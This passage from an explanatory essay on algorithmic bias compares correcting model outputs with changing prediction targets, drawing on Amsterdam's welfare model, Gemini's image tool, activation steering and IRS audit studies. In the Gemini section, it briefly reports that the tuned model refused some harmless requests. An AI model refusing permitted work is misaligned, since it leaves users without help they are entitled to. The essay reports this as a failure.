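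In mid-2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports found that women were now 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. In November 2023 the city ended the project, which had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

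Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The excess flags probably came from a threshold that was too low, since the training data contained many more problem cases than real life. A higher threshold could have fixed that, but the low threshold doesn't explain which groups were harmed. The correction for nationality may have been too strong for the people who applied in 2023, but it did not target gender. Some of the difference could also be due to chance, because the pilot was small and the published figures have no margins of error.

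The pilot did not provide a clean comparison with people either. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, while Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed the same applications. When the pilot ended, screening went back to the caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". It is still fair to say that the correction failed in the way that mattered, because its success on old applications did not carry over to new ones.

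### Correcting what a model writes or draws

Text and image generators have no single score to adjust, so their developers usually correct them through further training or instructions. In February 2024 Google had to switch off one such correction by pausing all images of people in its Gemini app. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that users had found the app misrepresenting the race of historical figures about three weeks after it became able to draw people. Raghavan (2024) acknowledged for Google in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that some of the images were inaccurate or even offensive.

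Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. According to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*, the company said this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

Varying the people shown in generated images is reasonable for a prompt like "engineer", but it produces a false picture when the prompt is about a particular historical group. A correction that adds variety needs some way to distinguish these prompts, and the right mix of people depends on what the user wants the picture for.

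Researchers have also tried to correct language models without retraining them, by changing their activations. These are the lists of numbers that a model computes to represent text as it processes it. In activation steering, researchers look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept, such as a stereotype, and push the activations along it or away from it as the model generates text.

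*Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) used this method on the openings of biased sentences and reports that it worked, but its examples are less convincing. After "Women are not suitable for", the steered model continued with "recruiting Afghan, but a lot of men would be. Since 1998". The unsteered continuation was about sexual harassment. For "Men should always be the ones who", the steered version had women allowing men to "start the row". The steering clearly changed the text, but the first result is nonsense and the second still has men taking the lead. A test that only counted stereotyped phrases could score nonsense as an improvement.

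Hiring decisions give a clearer result because researchers can count them. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified a direction that represents expertise and pushed models along it while they judged candidates whose names suggested a race and gender. This changed the hiring rates of every model tested, which shows that the direction influences decisions. However, raising or lowering everyone's chances does not necessarily close a gap between groups.

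The paper also found that tests of a model's behaviour often understate the distinctions it makes internally. A developer could therefore equalise the visible hiring rates and leave a difference that reappears when the task changes. Wang, Shen and Thaler report in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* that preference training shifted their models' internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired, and those of gender and race towards higher odds. Steering all three in the same direction would thus reduce one disparity and increase the others.

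## Does changing the problem work better than correcting the outputs?

Changing what a model predicts can reduce a bias much more than correcting the model, at least when the bias comes from the target. The most direct evidence concerns the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which has used models since the 1970s to help decide which tax returns to audit. For 2014 returns, it audited people with the lowest incomes at a higher rate than any other income group except those earning nearly $1 million. Yet its random audits from around that time show that errors were more common at higher incomes, and that the top-earning tenth of taxpayers underpaid the most.

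### A comparison on US tax audits

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, tested whether different models would narrow or widen this mismatch. They used about 71,900 returns that the IRS had picked at random and checked almost line by line between 2010 and 2014, so they knew what an audit of each one would find. Each model ranked the taxpayers, and the researchers simulated auditing the top 0.644%, which was the IRS's average rate, or about 1.1 million audits a year.

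Some models predicted whether a return understated the tax due by more than $200, and others predicted the amount of the understatement. The results below come from random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, except for those from one linear model similar to the ones the IRS has historically used.

| Target and correction | Tax recovered per year | Audits that found nothing | Cost to the IRS |
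|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there is an error, linear model | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Whether there is an error, random forest | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| The same, with equal audit rates across incomes | $2.75 billion | 8.0% | $0.07 billion |
| The same, with equal true positive rates | $0.69 billion | 12.4% | $0.15 billion |
| The same, with equalized odds | $0.53 billion | 13.6% | $0.15 billion |
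| The same, with audit rates that never fall as income rises | $3.00 billion | 4.0% | $0.10 billion |
| The amount of the error, random forest | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

The random forest that predicted whether a return contained an error did so very well, but it selected nobody from the top-earning fifth of taxpayers for audit. The one that predicted the size of the error selected mostly high-income taxpayers, and its audit rates by income were close to those of a hypothetical auditor who knew every error in advance and picked the largest.

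The two targets give different rankings because

$$E[\text{amount}] = P(\text{error}) \times E[\text{amount} \mid \text{error}]$$

and a yes-or-no model considers only the first factor. Suppose a shop worker has a 95% chance of having underpaid by $1,000, and a business owner has a 60% chance of having underpaid by $50,000. The yes-or-no model puts the shop worker first. The expected amounts are $950 and $30,000, so the other model puts the business owner first. Black and colleagues suggest that errors by people with high incomes are harder to predict, which would push a yes-or-no model towards everyone else.

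The corrections recovered less tax and did little to bring audits into line with errors. The first three were constraints on training. They worked as intended across all of the model's yes-or-no predictions. But the IRS can audit only the few people at the top of the ranking, and the constraints no longer held among those people. The researchers don't explain why revenue fell so far. The constraints may have disturbed the order of people at the very top. An unconstrained model trained on a sample of the same size recovered $3.19 billion, so the smaller training set is not the reason.

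Group-specific thresholds, the usual way to correct outputs, did no better. Under two of the three criteria, they left audit rates unchanged, because a new threshold mainly affects borderline cases and the IRS audits the people with the most confident predictions. Under the third, equalized odds, the paper's text describes a shift towards low incomes, but its tables show every audit going to the top tenth by income.

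The rule that audit rates must never fall as income rises was also an output correction. It cost only $50 million in lost revenue, but it changed little. The corrected system met the rule by applying the same audit rate to every income group above the lowest 30%. A stricter rule could have forced more audits onto top earners, but within each income group the model would still have picked people who were likely to have made errors, regardless of the size of those errors.

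### What the new target costs

Switching from the yes-or-no model to one that predicts amounts would raise the number of audits that find nothing from about 39,000 to about 262,000, out of 1.1 million audits a year. An official who mainly wants to leave honest taxpayers alone could reasonably prefer the yes-or-no model.

Some of the gain also comes from replacing the random forest, a modern classifier that had made the results worse. The linear model had the same target but recovered twice as much, and its audit rates rose roughly with income. The random forest did worse because it predicted the wrong target more accurately. Predicting amounts adds about $7 billion compared with the random forest, but only about $4 billion compared with the linear model.

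The new target also needs a larger budget. Audits chosen this way would cost about $500 million a year, while the researchers estimate that the IRS spent an average of $125 million. If the IRS worked down each ranking until it had spent $125 million, it would recover $2.2 billion with the model that predicts amounts and $3.7 billion with the yes-or-no model.

An agency with little money might rank people by the tax it expects to recover per dollar of audit cost. This ranking sends audits almost entirely to people with low incomes, even if the model predicts dollar amounts, because auditing someone in the top tenth of incomes can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. It is estimated to recover $21.1 billion for $125 million. The estimated recovery is probably too high, because it combines errors found by thorough research audits with the cost of much simpler routine audits.

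Audits of poorer people are cheap partly because the IRS chooses to do most of them by post and to treat a failure to reply as an admission. In one study of people who claimed a tax credit for low earners, up to 75% of those found non-compliant in postal audits had not replied, had not received the letter or had sent too little evidence. When audits are ranked by return on cost, an earlier decision about how to treat poor taxpayers therefore becomes a reason to audit more of them.

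Developers can also improve a yes-or-no target without replacing it with an amount. When the researchers counted only errors above $10,000, audits went almost exclusively to people with high incomes and recovered about $10 billion. With a threshold of $5,000, however, the model concentrated audits on people with low incomes even more than before. Developers would have to test a new target, since even a change in the right direction can make this concentration worse.

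### Race and the errors the IRS pursued

The choice of target also affects how often taxpayers of different races are audited. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated that the IRS audited black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers for the 2014 tax year. The IRS does not record race, so they inferred it from names and neighbourhoods. The range comes from two methods, one that should understate the difference and one that should overstate it.

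Roughly 70% of the difference arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low earners and can pay them more than they owe in tax. Software selects most of these claimants for audit without using race. The IRS's main programme for them targeted overclaimed credits, but claimants can also underpay by hiding income. Elzayn and colleagues used random audits to simulate selection with each objective, keeping the total number of audits constant. The rates below come from the method that should understate the difference.

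| Basis for selecting claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underpayment found |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS practice | 3.00% | 1.04% | not reported |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Actual total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

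The simulated search for overclaimed credits came close to the IRS's actual results. Large overclaims usually involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. Black claimants made this mistake more often, probably in part because the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even one they help support. The largest total underpayments came mostly from business owners who hid so much income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and these owners were disproportionately not black.

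These results separate bias in the target from errors in prediction. The difference in audit rates was 1.96 percentage points. If the IRS had known exactly who overclaimed credits and by how much, the difference would still have been 1.08 points, more than half as large. Prediction errors probably added the rest. For example, the IRS uses birth certificates to check who may claim a child, and the certificates of children claimed by black taxpayers more often lack information about the father.

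A model that predicts total underpayment also makes errors. It selects black claimants at about a quarter of the rate of other claimants, whereas with perfect knowledge of underpayment, the IRS would select them at just under half the rate of others. If the IRS adopted this target, it might still need to correct the model, this time in the opposite direction.

An audit costs the IRS about $370 if the claimant has substantial business income and about $23 otherwise. Predicting total underpayment would raise the share of the more expensive audits from 3% to 93% and the total cost of auditing claimants nearly tenfold. The extra tax found would be worth far more than the extra cost, and the racial pattern stayed much the same when Elzayn and colleagues took costs into account. But the IRS has a limited number of trained examiners, so in the short term it would probably have to audit fewer claimants.

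According to Elzayn and colleagues, Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits. In 2023 the IRS announced plans to study whether it could audit more business deductions by mail, which would make the other objective cheaper to pursue.

### Equal errors on the wrong target

In the invented clinic, a model can have equal error rates across groups and still leave the real disparity intact. The two groups are equally ill, but the clinic spends less on group B, so a model that predicts spending perfectly gives group A 400 of the 500 places. Suppose the clinic calls patients "expensive" if they will cost at least $7,000. The model selects every expensive patient and nobody else, so its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups. It already satisfies equalized odds, so correcting its outputs to meet that standard would change nothing.

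Correcting a less accurate model would not help much either. If it found 90% of the expensive patients in group A (360 of 400) but only 70% in group B (70 of 100), lowering the threshold for group B could raise that group's rate to 90%. That would add 20 patients from group B, but the model would still find four times as many patients in group A (360 versus 90).

Equal selection rates would solve the clinic's problem, but only because the groups are equally ill. Each group would get 250 places, and they would go to its sickest members, because spending ranks patients correctly within each group. In the hospital data of Obermeyer and colleagues, black patients were sicker on average, so equal selection rates would have reduced their share of the places even though it needed to rise.

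The clinic can set the right share for each group only if it has some measure of patients' need. If it has that measure for most patients, it can train the model to predict need directly. If it has it only for a small sample, it may be able to estimate the right shares but not train a good model, so correcting the outputs could be more practical.

### When a correction is enough

Correcting the outputs is enough if the target is sound and the model only makes different errors for different groups. Suppose the clinic tests everyone and trains its model to predict the true number of conditions. The model predicts one condition too few for every patient in group B, because these patients visit less often and their records contain less information. The clinic has 500 places and takes everyone with a score of at least eight, 300 patients from group A and 200 from group B. Adding one to every score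 in group B removes the error, and changing the target would bring no further improvement.

Cruz and Hardt's results in favour of simple thresholds come from census data, where the prediction target is probably sound. Amsterdam's welfare model had a less reliable target, because its labels partly recorded caseworkers' opinions. Equal error rates would therefore have been hard to interpret even if they had lasted.

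Adding carefully chosen training data can also reduce bias. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* examined a standard chest X-ray model that missed disease more often in some groups, including black patients. Choosing more carefully which patients' X-rays to add to the training data reduced the gap in accuracy by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the medical finding.

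The paper's method for comparing targets can also help a developer decide between collecting data and changing the target. It estimates how many records a model would need to learn the patterns in each group. If the estimates differ greatly for people with the same label, the label may mean different things in the two groups. The estimates for black and white patients differed by about 40% when high risk was defined by total costs, but did not differ significantly when it was defined by chronic conditions.

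### Choosing among targets

Several targets may be reasonable, with none clearly the best. A lender that wants to predict default, for example, has to decide how many missed payments count. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, studied how much such choices affect who gets selected. They trained a separate model for each target and combined the predictions into a weighted average:

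$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k\, \hat{y}^{(k)}(x), \qquad \alpha_k \geq 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k = 1$$

Here $\hat{y}^{(k)}(x)$ is the prediction of target *k* for a person with characteristics *x*, converted to a common scale, and $\alpha_k$ is the weight on that target. Some public agencies already use a similar method. For example, a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, ranks homeless people for housing by adding up predictions of psychiatric hospital stays, jail bookings and frequent emergency visits.

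Watson-Daniels and colleagues applied the method to the synthetic version of Obermeyer's hospital data, with the same three targets, and searched for the weights that would put the most black patients among the 3% with the highest scores. The best weights were 95% on chronic conditions, 5% on total costs and zero on avoidable costs, so the combination differed little from predicting chronic conditions alone. Maximising one group's share is also a questionable goal. It is easiest to defend if every target in the mixture is a reasonable measure of need, because the search then only settles how to weight reasonable measures, which the hospital would otherwise decide on some other basis.

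Changing the weights could alter the decision for nearly 5% of patients, compared with only 1% to 2% when choosing among almost equally accurate models of a single target. A patient who narrowly missed a place could fairly ask why the hospital chose those weights. But when the programme took 10% of patients, more than half of those selected would have got a place under any weights.

### Leaving out inputs

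Removing inputs can also reduce label bias. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a simple rule for models in which the extra input has a linear effect. Under this rule, the input should be left out if, among people who are otherwise alike, it goes up with the proxy but goes down with the true quantity or is unrelated to it. Last year's costs meet this criterion in the clinic, because among patients with the same number of conditions, higher past costs predict higher future costs but are unrelated to need.

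Removing inputs does not help if the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise. In that case, more inputs generally improve predictions of both the proxy and the truth, so the usual advice to include every input is right.

### The legal search for a less biased model

US law can push companies to look for alternatives of this kind. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a company may have to replace a model that disadvantages a protected group if another model performs equally well and disadvantages the group less. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes such a search at Upstart, which uses a model to assess loan applicants. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, was concerned that the model used information about applicants' education. In 2020, the NAACP and Upstart agreed to an investigation by the law firm Relman Colfax.

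The investigators found a legally relevant difference between the selection rates of black and white applicants. They rejected the usual fairness corrections because using race to shape a model's decisions carries legal risks. Instead, they tested models with different combinations of inputs and found one that was less discriminatory but performed somewhat worse. The law was unsettled on how much worse an alternative could perform, and Upstart had updated its model before the search ended.

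Black, Naidu and colleagues argue that investigators should search the whole design process, including the choice of target, not just the inputs. A developer can use data on race to compare finished models without using race in any decision, so changing the target should be legally safer than setting a separate threshold for each group. But a court would probably judge performance on the company's existing target, and if that target is biased, a model that serves the real purpose better could appear worse. The doctrine may also be losing federal support, as the proposal to rescind the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's hiring guidelines suggests.

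### Why the problem often stays the same

In many fields, including policing, no better target is available. Even the random tax audits miss some evasion by people with high incomes, so a model trained on them may still be too lenient towards the rich.

Even where better data exist, people may disagree about the goal. Tax audits can raise money, deter cheating or recover wrongly paid credits. Someone who considers wrongly paid credits worse than hidden business income could defend the IRS's target, and would dispute that the resulting difference between groups is unjustified. Data can show what is lost with each choice and who bears the burden, but not which goal is right.

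An organisation may also have good reasons to keep a poor target. After years of budget cuts, the IRS audited only 2.2% of people earning between $1 million and $5 million in 2016, down from about 8% in 2010. Between 2010 and 2019, it lost 15% of the examiners who conduct audits by post and 25% to 40% of those who conduct them in person. In-person audits are more common for people with high incomes. A new model would not give the IRS the staff to audit the people it selected.

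Finding the fault in a target also takes skill. Black, Naidu and colleagues gave 37 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, a lecture on how design choices cause harm and then asked them to analyse an example. In a group studying organ transplants, some students described the task as deciding who should receive an organ, and others as predicting who would. A model trained to predict who would receive an organ would copy past decisions, as the hiring firm's model did.

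Researchers have paid much less attention to problem formulation than to later stages. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) reviewed 95 studies and found that they concentrated on correcting outputs and gave less attention to early intervention and the root causes of bias. The review searched for papers that mention both software and fairness, which may have excluded work from economics or medicine. However, Black, Naidu and colleagues also found problem formulation understudied in the fairness literature they surveyed.

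Direct comparisons are even rarer for general-purpose language models. The closest is probably the experiment by Dubois and colleagues on turning users' statements into questions, but it was about sycophancy rather than bias between groups.

### Whether to predict at all

Some researchers object to treating these decisions as prediction problems at all. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan question whether it is legitimate to base decisions with serious consequences on algorithms designed for predictive accuracy. Liu, Raji and colleagues, including all four of these researchers, argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) that a prediction system is a change of policy, and that organisations should judge it by its effects on people.

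The people at greatest risk are not necessarily those whom help would benefit most. Suppose that extra care cuts the chance of an emergency admission from 60% to 55% for the clinic's sickest patients, and from 40% to 20% for moderately ill ones. Giving 100 places to the sickest would prevent 5 admissions, while giving them to the moderately ill would prevent 20. Even an unbiased model of illness would rank the sickest first. To identify the patients who would benefit most, the clinic would need to estimate the effect of care, preferably from an experiment. It might then still knowingly choose to help the sickest first.

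Accurate predictions can also fail to change anything. A study of Wisconsin's system for identifying pupils at risk of dropping out suggested that it had little or no effect on their success. In another large pilot, a tool avoided the problem of predicting risk alone by recommending the employment programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker, but caseworkers largely ignored it.

The main objection to giving up prediction is that an organisation still has to choose people somehow. Without a model, judges use their own discretion and housing agencies use priority categories, which may reflect old ideas about who deserves help. Either could be more biased than a model, and Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases of their own. Prediction has also helped in some cases. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that used student data raised the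 graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the advice and the data together, so it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

Liu and colleagues leave room for prediction, but they want organisations to compare a proposed system with their current practice and with other uses of the same money. For the IRS, the alternatives might include hiring more examiners. Congress could also simplify the rules on who may claim a child, which might prevent many of the mistakes that now lead to audits of black taxpayers.
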